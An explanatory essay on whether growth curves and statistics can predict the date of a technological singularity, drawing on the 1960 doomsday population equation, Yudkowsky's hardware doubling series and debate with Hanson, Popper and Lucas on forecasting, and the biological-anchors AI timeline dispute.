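# Whether mathematics and statistics can predict the date of a technological singularity

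## What a date for the singularity would be a date of

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, usually through smarter-than-human intelligence, begins to advance too fast for people to follow or control. For decades mathematicians, engineers and futurists have tried to predict when it will come, often by fitting a curve to past data and finding the date at which the curve grows without limit. One famous calculation of this sort was about population rather than computers. In *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They found that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The title of Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960), published fifteen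 days later, omits that condition.

The day has now passed, and population had fallen below the predicted curve decades earlier. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who explains that the exact day was a joke (13 November was von Foerster's birthday) and that the stated error was five and a half years either way, which gives a range from spring 2021 to spring 2032. Still, it was clear what was supposed to happen. The population would pass every finite number, and anybody could compare the curve with census figures along the way. It is much harder to say what would have to happen on the predicted date of a technological singularity for the prediction to come true.

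### Several events under one name

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 a conversation with John von Neumann about how accelerating technology seemed to approach a singularity in human history, beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a more specific possibility, an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later popularized the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used it for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, a point where "our models must be discarded".

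Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collected nine meanings from the literature:

- accelerating change
- technology that speeds up its own improvement
- an intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a prediction horizon, past which nobody can foresee events
- a shift to a new form of organisation, for instance when posthumans succeed humanity
- a crisis that growing complexity brings on
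- an inflexion point, where progress stops speeding up and starts to slow
- infinite progress within a finite time, which few people, if any, think plausible

Most uses of "singularity" refer to accelerating change, the prediction horizon or the intelligence explosion. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished the same three meanings in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

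The start of Good's explosion could in principle be dated to the completion of the first machine able to improve on its own design. Good thought it more probable than not that this would happen in the twentieth century. But the date also depends on which feedback loops an explosion needs. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates three, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop would probably become automatic first and chip production last. Chip production also has the longest time lags, because it requires new factories. Yudkowsky's essay compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction. It takes off once each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and a chart of computing power does not show when that happens.

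The prediction horizon is even harder to date. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept to that range. But the range was for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and he treated the loss of foresight as a consequence. Sandberg describes an economic model in which small errors about the present state of a market grow exponentially, so that forecasts become worthless beyond a certain time ahead. That kind of horizon is an interval measured from the present, so it moves forward as time passes and is never reached.

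Advocates of accelerating change say it has been going on for centuries, so dating a singularity requires deciding how much change is enough. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate, made that decision openly in 2005. According to AI Impacts, a project that collects arguments and data about the future of AI, he rejected the early 2030s because human intelligence would not yet have expanded profoundly enough. He chose the mid-2040s because each year's new computing capacity would by then be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. In the publisher's description of a later book by Kurzweil, AI exceeds human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, becomes superintelligent during the 2030s, and connects directly with human brains by 2045, and only the last of these events is called "the Singularity". A reader who agreed with all of Kurzweil's forecasts but defined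 the singularity as the arrival of superintelligence would have to date it to the 2030s.

If "singularity" means an inflexion point, its date may already have passed. Sandberg cites D. J. LePoire's attempt to fit the history of physics to an S-shaped curve, which put the midpoint at 1925. The same survey cites a study of accelerating economic crises that points to about 2080. The two dates are 155 years apart, but they hardly conflict, since they refer to different things. Yudkowsky had a more basic complaint, that the inflexion point is a definition with no argument for why that moment should matter.

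It is also unsafe to average across the three main groups. Yudkowsky accepted that their modest versions support one another, but he held that their strong versions conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and on to 2099 assumes that the new minds don't change the pace of progress and that the world after them is predictable. The first assumption contradicts the intelligence explosion, and the second contradicts the prediction horizon.

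Even if "singularity" is given one fixed meaning, the event may not fall on a single day. In a talk, Vinge (2005) distinguished a hard takeoff, which might last less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning, from a soft takeoff, which would last years and whose beginning and end people might dispute. A forecast accurate to the month makes sense for a hard takeoff but is too precise for a soft one.

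Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, defines a singularity hypothesis by a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version he examines, the quantity is the general intelligence of machines that improve themselves. The level it must reach is again a matter of choice. Some advocates set it at 100 to 1,000 times the human level, while the philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

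### Three ways for a quantity to grow

The kind of growth determines whether the mathematics itself gives a date. Let x be the quantity and dx/dt the speed at which it is growing at a given moment.

Exponential growth follows dx/dt = rx. The speed of growth is proportional to x, so each unit of x contributes equally however many units there are, and the doubling time is constant.

Hyperbolic growth follows dx/dt = ax^(1+k), with k greater than zero, so each unit contributes more as the total rises. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes the 1960 population model in this form, with k close to 1. (The original paper has 1/k where he has k.) Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that human populations might grow this way because people communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population may be better at overcoming the hazards of nature. If x starts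 at x₀, the solution is x = x₀ / (1 − akx₀^k t)^(1/k). The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(akx₀^k), when x becomes infinite. This is called a finite-time singularity, and hyperbolic growth is the only one of the three cases in which the equation itself gives a date.

Logistic growth follows dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), where K is a ceiling. While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. As x nears K, the bracket approaches zero and growth slows to a stop. Biologists have found that this curve fits populations of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well, since crowding makes life harder for each member.

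Doubling times show the difference most clearly. In the table, the exponential and hyperbolic series both take ten years to double the first time. The logistic series has the same r as the exponential one and starts at 1 per cent of its ceiling.

| Doubling | Exponential (years) | Hyperbolic, k = 1 (years) | Logistic (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 2nd | 10 | 5 | 10.3 |
| 3rd | 10 | 2.5 | 10.6 |
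| 4th | 10 | 1.25 | 11.3 |
| 5th | 10 | 0.63 | 13.0 |
| 6th | 10 | 0.31 | 19.2 |
| 7th | 10 | 0.16 | never |

The seven hyperbolic doubling times in the table add up to about 19.8 years, and each further doubling takes half of the time left, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. The 1960 curve behaves in the same way. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the doubling time on this curve was about 30 years in 1960, had shrunk to five years by 2016, and was down to six months when 2025 ended. The first three logistic doubling times each differ from the exponential ones by less than eight months, so with slightly noisy data from that period it would be hard to tell that growth had a ceiling.

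The date depends heavily on the exponent k. If the first doubling takes ten years, the quantity reaches infinity after 20 years when k = 1, about 149 years when k = 0.1, and about 1,450 years when k = 0.01. When k = 0, growth is exponential and there is no such date.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) compares 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1, with 2^t, which is finite and has a finite slope at every date. Many people who expect a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, like that of 2^t. An exponential curve has no singular point, and every stretch of it looks the same once rescaled. To get a date from it, they must add a threshold, a level of x at which they agree to say that the singularity has come. The date then depends on both the growth rate and the threshold. By Thorstad's figures, a thousandfold rise takes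 almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, but 20 years if the quantity doubles every two years. With that two-year doubling, a hundredfold rise would take nearly seven years less.

Thorstad points out that "accelerating" also has two meanings. A quantity that grows exponentially accelerates in absolute terms, because it adds more units each year, but its percentage growth rate stays constant. Hyperbolic growth accelerates in both senses. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Thorstad cites, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has multiplied a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months.

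Walsh also worries about units. If we measure intelligence on a logarithmic scale, exponential growth becomes a straight line and no longer looks dramatic. A logarithmic scale would not remove the singularity from hyperbolic growth, since the logarithm of 1/(1 − t) is still infinite at t = 1, but a scale with a maximum score would. Unlike population, which is naturally counted in people, intelligence has no agreed unit, so the shape of its growth curve depends partly on the scale we choose.

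None of this makes a technological singularity impossible. Vinge stressed in 2005 that his term did not require anything to become infinite, noting that in mathematics a singularity can be any place where some regularity is lost. Sandberg adds that infinities in a growth model, like those in theories of gravity, probably mark the limits of the model, and that some other kind of growth or some neglected factor takes over before the curve reaches infinity. If he is right, the date at which a hyperbola reaches infinity is best read as a date by which the equation must have failed.

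### Kinds of claim about a date

A date can also be a projection, a forecast or a target. A projection is the date that follows if stated assumptions hold. A forecast is a claim about when something will happen, and the best forecasts spread probability over a range of dates. A target is the date by which someone intends to make something happen.

The 1960 paper made a projection, because its date was conditional on an "if", and IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) describes it that way. Population could depart from the projection even if the arithmetic were correct. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 was a forecast, because he said a date outside it would surprise him, although he attached no probability to it. An engineer who promises a bridge by June has set a target date, and if the bridge is late, the fault may lie with the work or the budget rather than with a mistaken inference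 from past bridges.

A projection or forecast may rest on a trend extrapolation, which extends a curve fitted to past data, or on a causal model, which states what produces the growth and therefore what would change it. The same equation can serve as either. Von Foerster and colleagues offered a causal explanation of their formula based on coalitions, but they also remarked that the formula described the population record adequately without it. Used only as a fitted curve, the formula gives a date but does not show what might prevent the predicted event.

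In 1993, Vinge based his dates largely on a trend, the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also made a causal claim about how that trend could end: if engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, the hardware curves would level off in the early 2000s and no runaway would follow. Even a careful fit to the earlier part of the curve would not have revealed this possibility. Sandberg sees a similar limit in the historical data used to estimate the date. Such data can bear on a process that is already under way, but they probably can't support or refute an intelligence explosion, because its cause, a machine that improves its own design, does not appear in them.

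## The argument that statistics describe the past but do not model the future

Yudkowsky wrote one of his first essays about that missing cause. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced *Staring into the Singularity* to a mailing list on 18 November 1996, when he was 17, and said that it tried to drive home the "utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". By May 2001 he had revised it to *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001). In the subtitle he asked what will happen to computing speeds, which were then doubling about every two years, when AIs do the research. Figures on past progress alone can't answer this, because human researchers made all of that progress.

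### Doublings that sum to four years

Yudkowsky illustrated the point with a calculation about computer hardware, which the economist Robin Hanson (1998) quoted at length in *Singularity*. Computer performance doubles every couple of years, a rate Yudkowsky attributed to "constant, unenhanced minds". If that rate continued, computers would match the human brain around 2035, and from then on the researchers could themselves be computers. Human-equivalent computers would take two years to double computer speeds, as people did. They would then think twice as fast, so another two years' worth of work would take them one calendar year. The next doubling would take six months, and computing power would go to infinity six months after that.

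The calendar times are 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 years and so on. They halve at each step, like the hyperbolic doubling times for k = 1, and add up to 4 years. A process that reaches human equivalence at the start of 2035 therefore becomes infinite at the start of 2039. Yudkowsky called this projection pessimistic because the machines in it get faster but no better at thinking.

Laurel Papworth, a blogger, reproduced a shorter version in 2005. It begins with three claims: computing speed doubles every two years, every two years of work, and every two *subjective* years of work. The first is a statistic. The second attributes the doubling to research instead of the passing of time. The third measures that work in the time researchers experience, so researchers who think faster need less calendar time. The shorter version also predicts that computers will match the brain in 2021, not 2035. At two years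 per doubling, this 14-year gap corresponds to a factor of 128 in the estimate of either the brain's power or the initial hardware's.

Chalmers (2016) calls this the argument for a speed explosion and credits it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who set it out before the essay was written, in the 1985 article *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence*.

The four-year figure also depends partly on the series' assumption that each improvement arrives all at once at the end of a project. If the researchers' speed s rises continuously instead, it follows ds/dt = rs², with r equal to (ln 2)/2 per year, and s becomes infinite after 1/r, or about 2.9 years. This is hyperbolic growth with k = 1, close to the equation that von Foerster and colleagues fitted to census estimates of world population. Yudkowsky, however, derived his curve from an assumption about who does the research.

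### What a measured rate leaves open

Behind the illustration is an argument in four steps:

1. People with ordinary human brains did the research during which computer speeds doubled every two years.
2. A technological singularity, as Yudkowsky used the term, begins when something other than an ordinary human brain does the research.
3. A rate measured with one kind of researcher need not hold for another kind.
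4. Nobody can therefore assume that the old doubling time will last through a singularity.

Statisticians would call this an identification problem. Data can't separate two explanations if the factor that distinguishes them never varied in the data. Suppose that each doubling takes 2/s^k years, where s is the researchers' speed of thought relative to a human's and k measures how much that speed matters. In all the data available to Yudkowsky, s was 1, so the formula gives a doubling time of 2 years for every value of k. Different values of k give different doubling times only once the researchers' speed of thought changes.

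| k | First three doublings after 2035 (years) | Speed becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5 | 2039 |
| 0.5 | 2, 1.4, 1 | about 2042 |
| 0.1 | 2, 1.9, 1.7 | about 2065 |
| 0 | 2, 2, 2 | never |

All four values of k fit the twentieth-century hardware record equally well, and a more accurate record would not help to choose between them. Yudkowsky's illustration uses k = 1. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) has ruled out faster-than-exponential growth of machine intelligence, which excludes every value of k above zero.

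The four steps do not show that progress will speed up after the event, because k = 0 is consistent with all of them. The case for an intelligence explosion needs a further premise about how much research gains from faster or better thinking. The steps also allow extrapolating the old rate up to the event, since human researchers do the work until then. The argument undermines the 2039 date but not the 2035 date.

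Yudkowsky partly accepted this. In *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, a message to the Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology, Yudkowsky (1998) called the argument from Moore's Law "specious". He allowed one exception, that a computing researcher who can describe exactly how to achieve a given level may take Moore's Law as the default assumption about when it will be achieved. A year later, in *Re: Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (1999) explained that he had marked a figure of 2020 with the letters CRNS, for "Current Rate No Singularity", which makes it a projection rather than a forecast.

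Extrapolating up to the event is also difficult if the event has no sharp beginning. AI programs may help with research for years before they can do it alone. In that case, s would rise gradually above 1 while forecasters were still using the old curve, and their date for human equivalence would be too late, other things being equal. But once s starts to vary, people can begin to measure k, so the lack of relevant data that Yudkowsky faced in the 1990s need not last.

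Growth could also be slower than the old rate predicts. The Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, has published a warning that nobody can extrapolate exponential growth in technology beyond its range of validity, and that even Moore's Law is now saturating. Physical limits on chips would slow the doublings even if the researchers stayed the same. A fitted rate depends on many conditions, and the intelligence of researchers is only one that might change.

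### The exchange with Hanson

Hanson had asked the list in September 1998 for the best argument for "explosive growth", meaning sudden and very rapid growth of the world economy. He asked which familiar processes Yudkowsky would accept as comparable, and suggested several, including the evolution of the biosphere, the growth of cities, the domestication of animals, scientific progress and advances in computer hardware.

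Yudkowsky accepted none of them. Nobody, he wrote, could have predicted Cro-Magnons by extrapolating from Neanderthals. He added that he was not offering this as an analogy in his own favour, because he considered reasoning by analogy worthless on either side. He wrote that "the concrete facts of cognitive science and fast-infrastructure technology" would drive the event. The latter meant technologies, such as nanotechnology, that could quickly produce huge amounts of computing hardware. Hanson had also asked what evidence could support such a theory if no analogy was relevant. Yudkowsky replied that the valid reasons for his hypothesis were accessible only through technical knowledge, which may have been true but gave an economist on the list nothing to test.

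The next day Hanson turned to the doubling series, which he called the closest he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. He took it to mean that hardware improves at a pace proportional to the computation used to improve it, but he could not tell whose computation Yudkowsky was counting. If all of humanity counts, the theory fits history poorly, because the population grew greatly for a long time while computer hardware did not improve at all. He also did not see why animal brains should not count. If only hardware researchers count, doubling times should have shortened over the previous half-century in proportion to their number. Hanson thought they had not, though he asked the list for figures. He doubted that assigning a crowd of people to computer research in about 1700 would have achieved much, or that doubling the number of researchers next year would double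 the pace.

In terms of the table, Hanson was arguing from history that k is less than 1. Statistics can be used to test such a claim even if they cannot supply a date, because a proposed cause should have had measurable effects in periods when it was already present. But his evidence was about the number of researchers, not their speed, which is what the series describes. Doubling engineers' speed would halve the time they need for a chain of dependent steps, unless they had to wait for factories or experiments, but doubling their number may not shorten it at all. Headcount figures therefore probably understate the effect of faster thought, which nobody had data on in 1998.

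Less than three hours later, in *Re: Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1998) gave up the series as a scenario. He wrote that he had meant it as an introduction to explosive growth and positive feedback, never as a technical argument. Nothing justified assuming that the eighteen-month doubling time would continue forever, or that AIs would have the same abilities as people. He kept the weaker claim that once technology can enhance intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how far technology has already come, and the *human* progress curve stops being a guide. He called the series a "least-case argument" because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and gains in the quality of thought, all of which would speed up progress.

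Hanson also refused to accept the scenario as a lower bound on future growth until Yudkowsky answered the reasons that he and another member of the list had given for thinking it too optimistic in other respects. Hanson was right on this point, because a scenario is a lower bound only if everything it omits would speed growth up, and this one omitted diminishing returns to research, which would slow growth down. He then asked for a technical analysis of timing and called what he had seen so far "suggestive prose".

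Yudkowsky refused to model superintelligence with elaborate equations of the sort economists use. He wrote that such equations had never successfully predicted the course of the human race and never would, so it was absurd to extend them to superintelligence. He could have drawn a graph of power, intelligence and speed from past trends in computing, records of economic revolutions and the runs of EURISKO, an early AI program that could modify its own rules of thumb, but he thought it would be a statistical lie. He had enough confidence in his rough models, and would not dress them in "impressive mathematical uniforms they are not entitled to wear". He referred Hanson to a summary subtitled "A Series of Educated Guesses" (Yudkowsky, 1998, in *Singularity Analysis*).

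This argument has some merit, because a curve through made-up points looks more reliable than the guesses behind it. But his general claim about equations was too strong. In 1958 United Nations demographers used assumptions about birth and death rates to project a world population of about 6.3 billion for the year 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The curve that von Foerster and colleagues fitted two years after the UN projection gives about 6.9 billion. Both methods used equations, but only the demographers' equations included birth and death rates, which were about to change, so only they could allow for a fall in birth rates.

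Yudkowsky later softened toward formal work. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he regretted that there had been very little attempt to deal formally with Good's thesis and proposed returns on cognitive reinvestment as the key issue. He did not return to hardware curves, though, and has written on his website that the kind of singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law".

### An estimate without equations

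Yudkowsky, then 19, still made specific predictions in the message in which he gave up the doubling series. He thought that with computing power equal to the human brain's and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could have an AI with greater-than-human scientific and technological abilities running within five years. The singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. With much less computing power, such as a substantial fraction of the internet of 1998, he would need about ten years. He also wrote that humanity had passed the point of no return in 1996.

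Yudkowsky's scepticism about equations doesn't directly refute his five-year claim, since he had not derived the claim from a curve. It resembles a builder's estimate, conditional on a budget and materials, and is similar in kind to the target date he gave for the singularity around the same time. People can often make useful estimates of this kind without mathematics because they, or others like them, have finished similar jobs. But nobody had built a machine with human-level intelligence, so there were no similar jobs to compare, and Yudkowsky had rejected all comparisons with other processes the day before.

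Yudkowsky's own account of his theory is a greater problem. In the earlier message he had written that it was advanced enough "to disprove, but not to prove", and that he could make few positive statements with it, but "within five years" is a positive statement. A theory that can only find flaws in other people's simulations might be used to show that a predicted obstacle is imaginary, but not to estimate how long the remaining work will take. He also only partly met his own standard for using Moore's Law, that the forecaster should be able to describe exactly how to reach the level in question. He had written a long description, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, but no one had tested whether a machine built that way would work.

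In 2008 Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, passed 10^15 operations per second, a common central estimate for the brain, and five years later no transhuman AI existed. This was not a fair test of Yudkowsky's five-year estimate, which also assumed a Manhattan Project that nobody gave him. He has since disowned his writings from 2001 and earlier. The episode still suggests that someone who refuses to extrapolate a curve can be overconfident about dates too. Hanson could attack the assumptions behind the doubling series one at a time because they were explicit, but he could not do the same with the five-year estimate.

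### Two older arguments of the same form

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no scientific method can predict the course of history, because history is strongly influenced by the growth of knowledge, and no scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. We cannot work out today what we will discover only tomorrow, because working it out would mean discovering it today. Popper thought that this held for any predictor, including a calculating machine trying to predict its own future results.

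In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagines someone in the Stone Age predicting that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. To answer, the forecaster has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and so has already invented the wheel.

Popper's proof works well against predictions of what people will discover but is much weaker against predictions of when, because one can date a discovery without describing it. For decades chip engineers expected the number of transistors on a chip to double within about two years, often without knowing which technique would make it possible. Conversely, physicists described the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012, so they knew what they were looking for long before anyone could have given the year. Someone who forecasts human-level AI for 2035 need not know its design, so Popper's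 proof does not show that the forecast is impossible.

Popper's argument does weaken the forecast if the date depends on an idea nobody has had yet. The forecaster then can't list the remaining steps and estimate how long each will take, and has to rely on the pace of earlier discoveries and hope that the missing one is about as hard. Popper's argument neither rules out nor supports this statistical bet. It also counts against Yudkowsky's positive hypothesis, because if nobody can say in advance what smarter minds will discover, nobody can be sure that they will discover how to make nanotechnology within a year.

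Popper's second argument in the same book bears more directly on curve-fitting. He distinguished laws, which hold wherever their conditions hold, from trends, which persist only as long as particular circumstances last. He thought that prophets of history went wrong by treating trends as laws. His example was population growth, which might follow a trend for hundreds or even thousands of years and then change within a decade. Von Foerster and colleagues published their curve three years later, and the growth rate of world population began to fall before 1970.

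The economist Robert Lucas made a related argument about fitted equations in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Governments used statistical models to compare policies, and these models included the Phillips curve, which showed that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. A government might conclude that it could lower unemployment by raising inflation. Lucas objected that the old relation reflected what workers and firms expected under the old policy. If inflation stays high, they come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, so unemployment returns to its earlier level while inflation remains high. In general, people's decisions depend on the policy they face, so a change of policy changes the relationships described by equations fitted to their earlier decisions.

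Lucas's argument closely resembles Yudkowsky's third step. In both, a relation looks stable because something behind it has stayed the same, and it fails when that thing changes. But Lucas's workers are the same people before and after the change, responding to new incentives, whereas in Yudkowsky's case something else replaces the workers. Lucas could therefore propose a remedy, building models on features that a new policy would leave alone, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Economists can then use these models to recalculate how the same people would act under different rules. Nobody has an equally well-tested account of what would stay constant when machines take over research. Yudkowsky's series assumes that the number of subjective years per doubling stays constant, and he said that nothing justified continuing this for ever.

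Lucas also allowed that fitted models could forecast well over short periods in which policy did not change. Applied to hardware, his argument gives reason to distrust only extrapolations that continue past the point where machines do the research. A change in the underlying process also does not always produce a visible break in the data. In 1995 the economists Neil Ericsson and John Irons surveyed the literature that cited Lucas and found hardly any evidence that his critique mattered for the equations economists had estimated. Whether a given change breaks a trend is an empirical question. People have changed computer research many times, with design software, automated factories and far larger teams, and the doublings continued for decades. Yudkowsky could reply that none of these changes altered the human brain.

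Popper's proof limits what anyone can say about the content of future discoveries, and Lucas's argument limits what anyone can infer from old data about the pace of research once machines replace human researchers. Neither rules out forecasting when the first machine able to take over the research will arrive.

### The dispute over biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra tried to forecast the arrival of transformative AI (TAI) in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then the year in which somebody could afford it.

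The first estimate relies on comparisons with biology, the "anchors" of the title. The lowest anchor is the computation a person's brain performs in about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds. If the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, that is about 10^24 operations. The highest is an estimate of all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10^41 operations. Cotra gave little weight to these extremes and more to anchors in between, most of which combine the size of the brain with the amount of data that neural networks of that size would need. She then projected the falling price of computation, the improving efficiency of algorithms, and the amount that companies or governments would be willing to spend. Combining these projections with the anchors gave a median date of about 2050.

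Yudkowsky replied in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive when computers use 20 watts. He saw no better reason to expect a machine to need the same amount of computation as a brain or as evolution, since it would use computation differently. How much it needs depends on how well its designers understand what they are doing, and a new idea can reduce the requirement enormously. The date therefore depends on several factors, and only the price of hardware makes a clean graph. Ignorance of any other factor can ruin the forecast.

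Suppose the computation in the largest affordable training run doubles every year, and we know this rate exactly. If the amount of computation required is uncertain by a factor of 1,000 in either direction, the date is still uncertain by about ten years in either direction. Cotra's lowest and highest anchors differ by 17 powers of ten, or about 56 doublings, so at the same rate their dates would be about 56 years apart. More accurate data on hardware prices would not narrow these ranges.

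Cotra included other factors, such as progress in algorithms, and expressed her uncertainty about the requirement as a probability distribution, as a careful forecaster should. Yudkowsky's objection applies to how she arrived at that distribution. No data on brains and machines determined how to weight the anchors, so she chose the weights by judgement, and the median date depends heavily on them.

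Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended forecasts of this kind. In *Are We "Trending Toward" Transformative AI?* (2021), he accepted that nobody could plot how impressive AI systems were and extend the line to transformative AI, because no agreed scale of impressiveness existed. He argued that forecasters could still look for underlying trends that make transformative AI more likely, such as the amount of affordable computation, and reason about what those trends would allow. In his December 2021 reply to Yudkowsky, he treated the anchors mainly as a way to set rough bounds. For instance, it would be surprising if transformative AI remained out of reach long after people could afford as much computation as evolution had used.

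This is a reasonable defence of a wide range, though it gives little support to the year 2050 in particular. It also assumes that enough computation would lead somebody to find a workable method, which hardware trends cannot establish. Cotra's own revision suggests how much the judgements matter. In 2022, within two years of her original estimate, she moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, largely because she had changed her mind about things that could not be plotted as a trend. These changes included setting a lower bar for transformative AI and thinking that kinds of training that needed less computation might suffice.

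Yudkowsky still thinks people can sometimes foresee an outcome while knowing very little about how it will come about, and he counts the eventual arrival of AGI among these outcomes. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares likewise consider it fairly easy to predict that people will eventually build something that the laws of physics allow and that many of them are trying to build, as happened with aircraft and nuclear weapons. The date is much harder to predict, and they say that nobody knows it.

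## Dates from growth curves that reach infinity

The equation of a hyperbola contains the year in which the quantity becomes infinite, which mathematicians call a pole. Anyone who fits a hyperbola to past data therefore gets a year, whether or not they know what drives the growth. World population is the best test of this method because people have been able to compare the 1960 curve with the real figures for 66 years.

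### The equation of 1960

Von Foerster and colleagues first imagined a population with unlimited food and no enemies. Each member has a fixed chance of reproducing and a fixed chance of dying. The difference between the two, which they called productivity, stays constant, so the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually make this model more realistic by having productivity fall as the population grows, which produces the logistic curve.

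For humans, the paper reversed the assumption. Animals that cannot communicate are in something like a competitive game, where one animal's gain is nearly always another's loss. Those that can communicate form coalitions, and in the extreme case the whole population acts as a single player whose only opponent is nature. A bigger coalition should be better at overcoming hazards, so productivity should rise with population. The paper supported this argument with only one sentence about the growth of societies, cities and mass communication.

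They then had three unknown numbers to find: the date of the pole, a constant that sets the scale, and an exponent. They found 24 estimates of world population, left out any that they suspected of merely repeating another, and chose the values that minimised the squared differences between the curve and the remaining data. With N for the number of people and t for the year, the result was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

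The curve differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent on average. The authors had tentatively assumed that productivity depended only weakly on population size, but an exponent so close to 1 means that the growth rate doubles whenever the population does.

The .87 in the fitted date already falls in mid-November, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* points out. A hundredth of a year is a little under four days, and von Foerster's birthday was one of the days .87 covers. The paper does not give his birthday as the reason for choosing that day.

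The stated error of 5.5 years either way measures how far scatter in the data could shift the pole if the equation held until then. It does not include the chance that people would start having fewer children. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" defends the assumption that the equation would hold by calculating that Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960 the record had to be extended by only 4 per cent to reach the pole, and the paper claims to predict the date to within about ten years.

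Extending the fitted curve from 1958 to the date when it reaches infinity adds only about four per cent to the time it covers, but a far larger share of the population growth. On the curve, population rose from about 95 million at the time of Christ to 2.7 billion in 1958, which is fewer than five doublings. It then doubles infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years.

The paper also argued that technology had always kept pace with population. Its curve had stayed close to the data through several technological revolutions, so food supply should keep up for at least three more generations. People would therefore not starve, though the paper joked that they would be "squeezed to death".

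"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also runs its population equation backwards. The equation gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it puts a lone "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, far earlier than any estimate of the age of the universe. The paper explains that its assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back. That is sensible, but it means the equation holds only under certain conditions, which could also change after 1960.

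### How population left the curve

The table compares the equation with United Nations estimates. The last column gives the yearly growth rate the population would have needed to stay on the curve.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth needed (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
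| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4 |

For about three decades, world population exceeded the equation's predictions. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby keeps a list of publications from the later debate. It includes a 1975 piece in *Science* in which the mathematician James Serrin asked whether doomsday was on target, and a 1987 item on world population with "Still Ahead of Schedule" in its title. The historian Alan MacEachern dates the departure from the curve to about 1993, which agrees with the table.

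The growth rate showed the equation failing much earlier than the total population did. According to IBTimes UK, the rate peaked in 1963 at about 2.3 per cent a year, when the equation required only 1.6 per cent. The actual rate then fell while the required rate rose, and they crossed in the mid-1970s. By 1993 the equation required 2.9 per cent and the actual rate was about 1.5. The total still looked right nearly twenty years after growth had become too slow for the equation, because it included the unusually fast growth of earlier years.

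The stated margin of error does not account for the failure either. If we move the date when the curve reaches infinity to 2032, the latest date it allows, and leave the other two numbers unchanged, the equation still gives almost 15 billion people for 2020.

Vesti.bg's *Проучване от 1960 г* (2026) reports modern experts' view that most population growth had come from better medicine, sanitation and food, which allowed more children to survive, rather than from larger families. As fewer children died, parents chose to have fewer children. Contraception, city life, and women's education and employment also reduced births. The 1960 equation could not represent any of this because it combined births and deaths in a single number.

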